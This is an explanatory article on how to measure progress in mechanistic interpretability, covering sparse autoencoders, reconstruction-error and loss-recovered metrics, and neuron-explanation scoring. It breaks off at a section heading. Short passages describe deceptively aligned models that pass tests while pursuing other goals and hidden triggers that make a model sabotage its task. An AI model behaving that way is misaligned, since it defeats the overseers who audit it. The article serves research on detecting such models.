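# How to tell whether long-term mechanistic interpretability research is paying off

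## What the research program promises and why its progress is hard to measure

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Developers choose a training procedure instead of writing those parts themselves. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does its task well, and even the people who ran it do not know what the numbers jointly compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to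 predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

These definitions require different evidence. A fragment of a specification might already improve predictions, even if the complete specification would be too long for anyone to use. Companies such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google DeepMind have funded this research for years, and how well it is going depends partly on the definition used.

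### Features and circuits

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each position in the list is, roughly, a neuron. Researchers search activations for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own computation that the network represents internally. The network often represents a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list.

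*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes how researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, after which the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Changing a model's behavior by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations is called steering. It provides stronger evidence than watching when a feature becomes active, because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. It does not establish that the model relies on the direction in the same way without intervention.

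A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together carry out one behavior. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could have memorized the answer, or it could work out the state first. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers had already found similar structures in image-recognition networks, such as a car detector that takes input from wheel detectors and responds when the wheels are below the car's body.

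### Why single neurons were not enough

Researchers could often read one neuron as one concept in those image networks, but they mostly could not in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

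The geometry makes this plausible. A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses these directions can represent far more than *n* features, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. The interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

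Researchers at Anthropic built a toy model of this in 2022, and Bereska and Gavves set out its mathematics. The input **x** is a list of feature values. The network compresses it into a shorter list, **h** = W**x**, and then reconstructs the input as **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**), where W is a table of learned weights, **b** is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between **x** and **x′**, with a heavier penalty for errors on more important features. Suppose there are five features and **h** has only two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. As the features become rarer, it represents more of them, until all five share the two dimensions.

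This shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it a large language model contains. The company Goodfire argued in November 2026 that neurons in language models are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, and that most of them have a single identifiable role. If Goodfire is right, some of the tools the field built to undo superposition solve a smaller problem than their designers believed. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) finds Goodfire's work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the large laboratories can say whether it carries over to models whose design is secret.

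The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its dictionary is a list of directions, usually with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. An encoder assigns each entry a strength for a given activation, and a sparsity limit forces nearly all of these strengths to zero. The SAE then multiplies each remaining entry by its strength and adds up the results, and training pushes this sum toward the original activation. Researchers hope that the few entries active at any moment correspond to the features the model is using.

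The sparsity limit forces the SAE to find patterns that recur across many texts. Without the limit, an SAE with a large enough dictionary could copy the activation perfectly and reveal nothing about it. To name an entry, researchers collect the passages in which it is active and choose a name themselves or have another AI model do it. Amodei's examples of entries that Anthropic's researchers identified this way include one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for "genres of music that express discontent".

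To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether a statement is false, gathers activations from examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. Probes take little compute and are often accurate. But a probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that it detects a correlation in the activations, which the model may not use.

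### What the program was meant to deliver

In a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes at length, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain current safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even anticipate the problems of powerful models "that have not yet been built".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet" and explained why Anthropic was making it. Suppose training methods improve until a model passes every behavioral test, including tests that deliberately tempt it to misbehave. The model might be safe, or it might be deceptively aligned, playing along with the tests while pursuing something else. Its outputs would look the same in both cases. Anthropic judged that telling the two cases apart was nearly impossible by other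 approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". The eventual goal was something like a code review, in which auditors read a model's mechanisms and either identify the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that the model is safe. Anthropic said it would change direction if other work came to look more promising, but did not say what evidence would persuade it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main focus was historically this same agenda of understanding models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact to support behavior. By December 2026, when the update appeared, the team had moved much of its effort to work expected to produce results sooner.

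In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he also bet strongly that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), a separate claim that people sometimes confuse with the 2027 goal. The MRI would be a general checkup, very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards), and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again to check the result.

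The 2027 goal is the more modest of the two, and it is hard to score. Amodei did not specify what detection rate counts as "reliably" or which problems "most" refers to, and "by 2027" could mean the beginning of that year or any point in it. A laboratory that uses interpretability tools to find several real problems in a model has made progress toward the goal, but it cannot tell whether it has found most of them without knowing how many the model has, including those no one has found.

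Anthropic still holds this aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei counts "how well we can look inside" a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it. But the time available has changed. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), warns that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

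### Why progress is hard to see

The models that most need checking do not exist yet. Anthropic said in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI arrives. Researchers therefore have to practise on today's models and assume that what they learn will carry over. The field's history gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Interpreting single neurons worked fairly well on image networks up to about 2020. When Anthropic's founders turned to language models, the vast majority of neurons made no sense on their own, and by Amodei's account this blocked progress for a while. Judging progress in 2020 by the number of readable neurons would have made the work ahead look easier than it was.

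Researchers also have no list of the true features of a real model, such as Claude, to compare with the features an SAE finds. Intuition is a poor substitute, because a network's method can surprise people even on a task they understand completely. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which ten plus five makes three. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognized the method only in retrospect.

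Strict checking is possible on networks of that size. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes a set of axioms that a valid interpretation must satisfy and uses a quantity, ε, to measure how far an interpretation falls short of them. The paper applies the axioms to a modular-addition network and to one that solves 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. Each network does a single task that has an exact mathematical definition, but a general-purpose language model has no such definition to start from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore calls for more networks whose correct explanation is known, and for stress tests that would expose "interpretability illusions", which are explanations that look convincing but are wrong. It also calls for measures of methods' average and worst-case performance,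 whereas researchers have tended to present the best cases.

Interpretability was supposed to be most useful for detecting deceptive models whose behavior gives no sign of the deception. Its progress is also hardest to measure on these models, because researchers can't confirm a diagnosis by looking at the model's behavior. They can get a known answer to check some diagnoses against by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it, but then they have to argue that planted problems resemble the ones that arise unintentionally.

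Without a direct test, people measure what they can, and a measurement may improve without the goal getting any closer. One example is "loss recovered", a common score for SAEs. Researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. They then place the result on a scale that runs from the model's performance with that activation set to zero up to the performance of the intact model. Setting the activation to zero does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction can score near the top. In the discussion under *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of brief posts on LessWrong, the researcher Leo Gao objected that the score "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the broader point that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

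### Four questions that a yardstick can answer

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists among the main obstacles the lack of accepted metrics for whether interpretations are faithful, complete or useful. Completeness is better treated as two questions: how much a description covers, and whether it leaves out anything that matters. Together with faithfulness and usefulness, that makes four questions, and a good result on one is surprisingly weak evidence about the others.

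Faithfulness is how closely a description matches what the network does. The story about Dallas, Texas and Austin is faithful if the model uses the "Texas" step to reach "Austin". It would be unfaithful if the model went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and the "Texas" feature was active but didn't affect the answer. Researchers can test this by suppressing the "Texas" feature and seeing whether the answer changes.

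A perfectly faithful account of that circuit still explains how the model handles only one kind of question, out of everything it can do. Coverage is how much of the model has been explained, and it depends on the choice of denominator. Researchers can measure the share of an activation that an SAE reproduces, the share of a model's parts that have a good explanation, or the share of its behavior that has been traced to mechanisms. A program could score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

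A description with high coverage can still miss something important. For example, a model might behave normally except on one prompt in a million, where a hidden trigger makes it sabotage its task. A description could account for all the other prompts and omit the only mechanism an auditor cares about. A rare feature contributes almost nothing to an average, so averages hide such cases. Some researchers wanted to avoid these omissions by listing every feature in a model, a goal known as enumerative safety.

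A description is useful if it helps someone catch a model misbehaving, correct it, or predict what it will do in a new situation. How it compares with other methods matters as much as the result itself, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks whether mechanistic explanations can beat black-box baselines, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team proposed to judge its work by this kind of standard, using proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on present models that stand in for the eventual goal. A probe that flags dangerous requests may do very well on such a task while leaving almost all of the model unexplained. That is a success for anyone who wanted a better safety filter, but at most a beginning for the code review that Anthropic described in 2023.

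## Reconstruction error and the part left unexplained

Training an SAE shrinks the difference between each activation and the SAE's copy of it. The size of that difference is therefore the easiest measure of coverage to obtain, and nearly every paper on SAEs reports it. The same SAE can look almost complete or badly incomplete depending on the scale used to report the error, even though the measure seems objective because nobody has to judge whether a feature's name fits. Some of the error may also remain however large the dictionary grows.

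### How researchers score a reconstruction

Let **x** be an activation and **x̂** the SAE's reconstruction of it. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = E‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / E‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

where **x̄** is the average activation, E takes the average over many tokens, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the numbers in a list. The denominator is the error one would make by ignoring the text and guessing the average activation every time. An FVU of 1 is no better than that guess, and 0 is perfect. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 explains 80% of the variance.

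This number means little without L0, the average number of dictionary entries with a nonzero strength on a given token. An SAE that uses more entries at once can reach a lower error without having found better features. In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so L0 equals *k*. Researchers usually train each SAE design at several values of L0, plot the error against L0, and prefer the design with the lowest curve.

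FVU weighs an error by its size, whether or not the model uses the part of the activation that came out wrong. Loss recovered, the score that Leo Gao criticized, measures the effect on the model instead. Researchers splice the SAE's output into the model and compare losses, where a low loss means that the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_clean) / (L_zero − L_clean)

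L_clean is the loss of the intact model, L_spliced is the loss with the SAE in place, and L_zero is the loss when researchers set the whole activation to zero. L_zero is so large that the score makes almost any SAE look better than it is.

### From loss to training compute

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.20 on some text. Language is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have a loss of, say, 1.70, which leaves 0.50 that better training could in principle remove. Splicing in an SAE raises the loss to 2.25, while zeroing the activation instead raises it to 12. The SAE therefore recovers 1 − 0.05/9.80, or 99.5%, of the loss.

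Now suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as training compute to the power −0.05, which is a plausible shape for such a law. The SAE has raised the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.55, a factor of 1.1. To make a model that much worse by training it less, a developer would have to divide its compute by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The spliced model therefore predicts text about as well as one trained with 15% of the original compute. Small changes in the spliced loss move this figure a great deal:

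| Loss with the SAE spliced in | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.21 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 2.25 | 99.5% | 15% |
| 2.30 | 99.0% | 3% |

Real results show the same gap. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, a figure they put in a footnote "for completeness". In the main text, they reported that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), listed this among the limitations as "roughly 10x less compute".

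Lucius Bushnaq argued later in 2024 that people should read all such results on this scale. Loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 does much more damage than one from 4.5 to 5.0. A model could lose most of its features and still get the common, easy predictions roughly right, which keeps the average loss low. Bushnaq found it hard to convert most papers' scores into compute, but guessed that most SAEs would come out between 1% and 10%, or worse. That guess is for one SAE at one layer, but researchers need SAEs at several layers at once to follow a circuit, and the damage can add up.

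The conversion depends heavily on the choice of scaling curve, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for a given model is usually hard to find. With an exponent of −0.10 instead of −0.05, the splice in the example would correspond to 39% of the compute instead of 15%. Nanda also thought that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute. Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. GPT-4 with an SAE spliced in may still know obscure facts that a smaller model never learned, while failing at things the smaller model does easily. The 10% figure does not mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features. A participant in the discussion suggested talking to the spliced model for a while to find out what it had become worse at, but researchers had seldom done this systematically.

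Even so, compute is a better scale than loss recovered because it has a meaningful endpoint. Other scales keep appearing. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research post, uses 2 − L_spliced/L_clean, which gives the invented SAE 97.7%. The post finds that the variance explained can rise as models grow while the SAE preserves their behavior less well. This makes FVU alone an unreliable measure of progress across generations of models.

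*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which uses the GPT-4 result as its example of the problem, narrows the gap by fine-tuning the language model to work with an unchanged SAE. The spliced model then predicts text better, but the SAE is now paired with a slightly different model. An auditor who wants to check the original model still has to show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

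### Taking the error apart

A large error would matter less if researchers knew that it was noise, or that a bigger dictionary would remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested both ideas by studying the error, the list of numbers **x** − **x̂** that an SAE leaves behind on each token. They used SAEs that other teams had trained on open models, namely Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

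They first predicted the size of the error on each token from the activation. A single weighted sum of the activation's numbers accounted for most of the variation in the error's squared length, typically 70% to 95%. If the SAE were failing at random, the activation would predict little of this variation. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Next they used a linear map from the activation to predict each component of the error itself. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the layer and the SAE, and about half in a typical case. So the SAE mostly misses whole subspaces of the activation, and a linear map can find them. The map explained a smaller share of the variance for SAEs with wider dictionaries.

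Adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction leaves a remainder that neither the dictionary nor the linear map explains. Engels and colleagues call this the nonlinear error. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with L0 near 60, it stayed at about 12.2% of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew from 16,000 entries to a million. The total error did shrink over that range, and they fitted a curve to it:

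FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of entries in the dictionary. The curve and the flat nonlinear part together split the error into three. The part that shrinks as W grows they attribute to absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear error is 0.122. Between 0.122 and the curve's floor of 0.186 lies a further 0.064 that the linear map can predict but that the dictionary would never capture at any size, which they call linear error. Working the formula through gives these values:

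| Dictionary entries | Total FVU | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 million | 0.220 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 10 million | 0.202 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 billion | 0.190 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Only the first two rows lie within the range of real SAEs. The other two extend the curve.

The names in the table are interpretations, which the experiments support to different degrees. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error separately. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on the linearly predictable part, and another AI model's explanations of its features scored about five percentage points lower. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture, though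 the difference is modest. Adding either kind of error back to the spliced reconstruction reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that error, so the predictions depend on the nonlinear part too.

They suspect that the SAE creates much of the nonlinear error by assigning slightly wrong strengths to the features it has. To check this, they built artificial activations from the output of an existing SAE, so that they knew exactly what the activations contained, and added noise either to the input or to the reconstruction. They could distinguish the two kinds of noise, and their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, so it relies on real activations resembling the output of an SAE.

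To test whether wrong strengths cause the error, the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower, more careful search for the strengths on each token. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They could also predict 6% to 10% of the total error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, which may help someone tracing a circuit but leaves most of the error unexplained.

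### What a floor would mean for larger dictionaries

One plan for covering a whole model is to keep enlarging the dictionary. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. On the curve for Gemma, halving the part of the error that can shrink takes a dictionary about nine times larger. Growing the dictionary from a million entries to a billion would lower the FVU only from 0.22 to 0.19, and about 85% of the error at a million entries would remain however large the dictionary became.

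A billion-entry dictionary could still be worth having, because it would presumably contain many rare features that a smaller one lacks, and an auditor might need one of them. But the floor means that scaling alone would never account for everything in the activation. A program that relied on scaling to do that would need a different kind of decomposition, and would do better to start looking for it before training the larger dictionaries.

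SAEs trained on GPT-4 follow a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues found that their fits improved substantially when they included a minimum error that more compute can't remove. Their curve for error against compute is 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084), where C is the compute used to train the SAE as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. If the curve held that far, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining (C = 1) would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest runs behind the curve used around a hundred-thousandth of that compute. Doubling *k*, the number of active features, lowers the minimum error by only about 6%. Larger language models also need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

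Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on reconstruction error, and suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause. If noise were the only cause, the floor would be no loss to interpretability, because the remaining error would contain nothing to explain. The Gemma results make this less likely, because adding back either kind of error improved the model's predictions.

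The evidence for a floor is not conclusive. The Gemma curve rests on dictionaries whose sizes span only a factor of 64, and a constant fitted to such a range can easily be off. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the origin of the constant as unresolved and finds two popular explanations insufficient. The first is that some features are spread over several layers, but this alone would not prevent an SAE from reconstructing the activation at one layer. The second is that some features form curves or surfaces instead of single directions, as the days of the week might form a circle. An SAE needs more and more entries to approximate a curve closely, but the error could still approach zero as the dictionary grows.

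The floor is also specific to one method, which rebuilds activations at one layer from sparse sums of fixed directions, with about 60 entries active. It does not show that a person could never understand the remaining 19%.

### Two kinds of dark matter

Researchers often call the unexplained part dark matter, after the invisible mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used the phrase instead for features too rare for current methods to find, which he suggested might be the vast majority of a model's features. An SAE with 13 million features covered some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood holds at least a hundred such places, a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features.

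Such features hardly affect FVU, which is an average over tokens. An SAE could therefore reach an FVU of 0.01 and still miss millions of features in Olah's sense, while one with a feature for every coffee shop in San Francisco could still have an FVU at the floor of 0.186. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that papers report several different quantities under this one name. One is the variance that Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left unexplained, which was up to 35%. Comparing such a figure with Olah's estimate, or with a compute-equivalent loss, does not show which model researchers understand better.

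### Errors that hurt more than their size suggests

According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that an SAE's reconstruction errors raise the model's loss more than random errors of the same size. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs systematically drop the parts of the activation that the model needs most.

Later experiments made the finding less alarming. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random errors with more realistic ones that pointed from one real activation toward another. These did as much harm as SAE errors of the same size. Random errors probably do little because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly runs through regions the model never uses, while an SAE's error lies among the directions in which real activations vary, and the model responds to those. But a harmless error and a damaging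 one can have the same FVU, so FVU cannot replace measuring the effect on the model's output.

### Whether a lower error makes a better dictionary

Reconstruction error measures how much an SAE leaves out. Researchers have also used it to choose between SAEs, assuming that at a given L0 the one with the lower error has found better features. Some evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries, which have lower errors, also tended to do better on other tests, such as whether some entry matches a feature researchers expected to find. At a fixed L0, a lower error reliably went with a lower loss after splicing.

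They warned in a footnote, however, that the trade-off between error and sparsity breaks down at the extreme. With infinitely many entries, an SAE could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would be meaningless. A more serious objection is that, in SAEs of ordinary size, the correct dictionary can have a higher error than a wrong one if L0 is too low.

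In an invented example, two features, A and B, point at right angles and have strength 1. They appear together on 20% of tokens, and each appears alone on another 10%. The correct dictionary has one entry for A and one for B. If the SAE may use only one entry per token, it must leave out A or B whenever both appear, so its average squared error is 0.20. If an entry pointing halfway between A and B replaces the entry for B, the SAE can rebuild the pair exactly and still use the entry for A when A appears alone. The only remaining error is on the 10% of tokens where B appears alone. The squared error there is 0.5, which averages to 0.05 over all tokens. The average error is three quarters lower, even though the dictionary no longer has an entry for B.

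If the SAE may use two entries per token, the ranking reverses, even though the features haven't changed. The correct dictionary now makes no error, while the mixed one still makes an error on B alone, because strengths can't be negative and so the SAE can't subtract A from the mixture.

The same thing happens in a larger toy model with 50 features, of which about 11 are present at a time. SAEs with an L0 of 1 reach a much lower error than the correct dictionary does at that L0, but nearly every entry they learn mixes unrelated features. At an L0 of 11, training recovers all 50 features exactly. On this argument, a given set of features has one correct L0 rather than a trade-off to optimize, and comparing errors at any other L0 can favor the worse dictionary.

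It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. In the toy model, the features are at right angles and their number is known. A real model may use ten features on one token and several hundred on another, and some of what it represents may not be sparse at all, in which case no single L0 is correct. But the objection requires only correlated features and an L0 below the true value, and language has plenty of correlations. Since nobody knows the true value for a model such as Gemma, an SAE with lower error at the same L0 may have achieved it by mixing features together. Google DeepMind's team, which had worked on improving this trade-off, later concluded that the metric had been misleading.

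Even at the right L0, reconstruction error cannot identify the features. The simplest demonstration is a rotation. If a dictionary has two entries at right angles, one for "French" and one for "angry", rotating both by 45 degrees within the plane they span makes each a mixture of the two. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that for a linear autoencoder with dictionary W and rotation Q, WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so every reconstruction is unchanged. Someone can still tell from both entries together whether a text is in French, but may not be able to from either one alone.

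A sparsity limit rules out many such rotations, since a mixed dictionary would usually need more active entries, but some ambiguity remains. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can obey the same limit on active entries and satisfy the same error bound while activating different entries on the same input. Two auditors, each using one of these encoders, would interpret the activation differently, and neither could use the reconstruction to show that their interpretation was the right one.

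SAEs with equal errors can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a small example that has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes only the first activation, to (1.5, 0), and another changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active entry per activation. But linear classifiers fitted to the two reconstructions distort different quantities, so which reconstruction is better depends on which quantity someone wants to read.

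Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with an added penalty for disagreement between the best linear readout from the reconstruction and the best one from the original activation. In three pairs of runs, this cut the disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% with practically the same reconstruction error as ordinary training, so ordinary training had been losing readable information unnecessarily. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts improved noticeably, but others got worse. The new SAEs also did worse on a standard test of whether GPT-2 can work out which person in a sentence receives something. In a single comparison on Pythia, another small model, they were no better at representing a concept with a few entries. Training SAEs to preserve chosen information helps preserve that information, but there is no sign yet that it produces cleaner features in general.

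Broader tests also suggest that the error is a weak guide. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests that includes detecting concepts and keeping different ones apart. On these tests, a better balance of error and sparsity did not reliably bring better results. The paper also cites evidence that rescaling the activations before training makes it easier to detect concepts from a few entries, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. The tests have problems too. Delisle and Tan mention a 2026 study by Chanin, which found that several benchmark scores were noisy or failed to track whether an SAE had recovered the true features when these were known.

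### Where the results stood in late 2026

By 2026, SAEs could score almost anywhere up to 100% on variance explained. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model with 7 billion parameters, but they showed that such a score is easy to get. Many language models produce a few extremely large activations on certain tokens. These massive activations mainly direct the model's attention and depend little on the meaning of the text. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE can score nearly 100% by reproducing that direction alone.

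Leaving that direction out, the same SAEs failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance. The reported score had understated the error on everything else by a factor of about 890. The arithmetic is simple. If a share *w* of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

FVU outside that direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − *w*)

When *w* is 0.9, the true error on the rest is ten times the reported error, and when *w* is 0.999, it is a thousand times the reported error. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model measured.

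The dominant direction also makes it harder to identify the most important features. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one entry, or with several that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out. Different training runs produce different sets of entries. If a researcher deletes one entry from such a set, the other components no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse, so the deleted entry looks very important. When Delisle and Tan retrained an SAE on GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the 50 entries that had seemed most important had no counterpart in the new SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 entries picked at random.

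Their fix is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterward. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 entries recurred in another run before the fix, and 73% to 99.5% did after it. The error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% for Qwen (from 33% to about 22%) but by less than 5% for the other models. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of entries recurred after the fix.

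Another method, which evens out the variance in all directions before training, reduced Qwen's error outside the dominant direction by slightly more. But it multiplied the *total* error by 2.4, so a researcher who compared SAEs by total FVU would have rejected it.

These SAEs were small, with four entries for every number in the activation, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only 5 million tokens. Larger ones would probably leave less than 33% unexplained. The correction matters much more for some published SAEs than for others. For Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported total. For the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, it is roughly a hundred times the reported total, but removing the extreme activations, as that team did in training, almost eliminates the gap. For the older Gemma and Llama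 SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, the two figures differ by only 2% to 5%, so massive activations probably do not explain the floor they found.

No comparable correction exists yet for the effect on the model's behavior. The GPT-4 result from 2024 remains the best-known compute-equivalent figure for a large model, and most papers since then have reported loss or variance instead. A laboratory could easily make the conversion to equivalent compute, since it has the smaller models and scaling curves required. For every new dictionary, it could then report the equivalent compute, the error outside the dominant direction, and the share of entries that recur in a second training run. If all three improved, that would be fair evidence that SAEs were covering more of the model, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could understand the entries.

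## How many of a model's parts can be explained

A dictionary can reproduce a model's activations well even if nobody understands its entries, so researchers also count how many of a model's neurons or SAE features they can explain. The published share of explained neurons rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. But the two figures come from different models and are based on different standards for what counts as explained, so the rise alone is weak evidence of progress.

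### How a description gets a score

Large models have too many neurons for people to read one at a time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to simulate how active the neuron should be on a piece of text. The description's score measures how well the simulated activations match the real ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) provides an open pipeline that does the same for SAE features.

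A simplified version asks only whether the neuron will be active. Suppose a neuron responds to sailing, and the description is "ships". A judge model that sees nothing but the description reads 1,000 new passages and makes a prediction for each:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts active | 16 (hits) | 9 (false alarms) |
| Judge predicts inactive | 4 (misses) | 971 |

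The judge caught 16 of the 20 active passages (80%), and 16 of its 25 positive predictions were right (64%). If the nine false alarms are mostly about oil tankers, a researcher can narrow the description to sailing ships and try again. Overall the judge was right 98.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 98% it would have scored by always answering "inactive". On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, always answering "inactive" would score 50%, and this description would score about 90%. The same description can therefore score from 64% to 98.7%, depending on the measure.

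A description's score also depends on which passages are used to test it. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of random text and the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations, but show several when one includes weaker ones. They therefore drew half of their test examples from across the whole range of activation strengths.

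Even an explanation with a perfect score would describe only when a neuron is active. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences, and the explanation's score would be the same in both cases.

### The baselines from 2023

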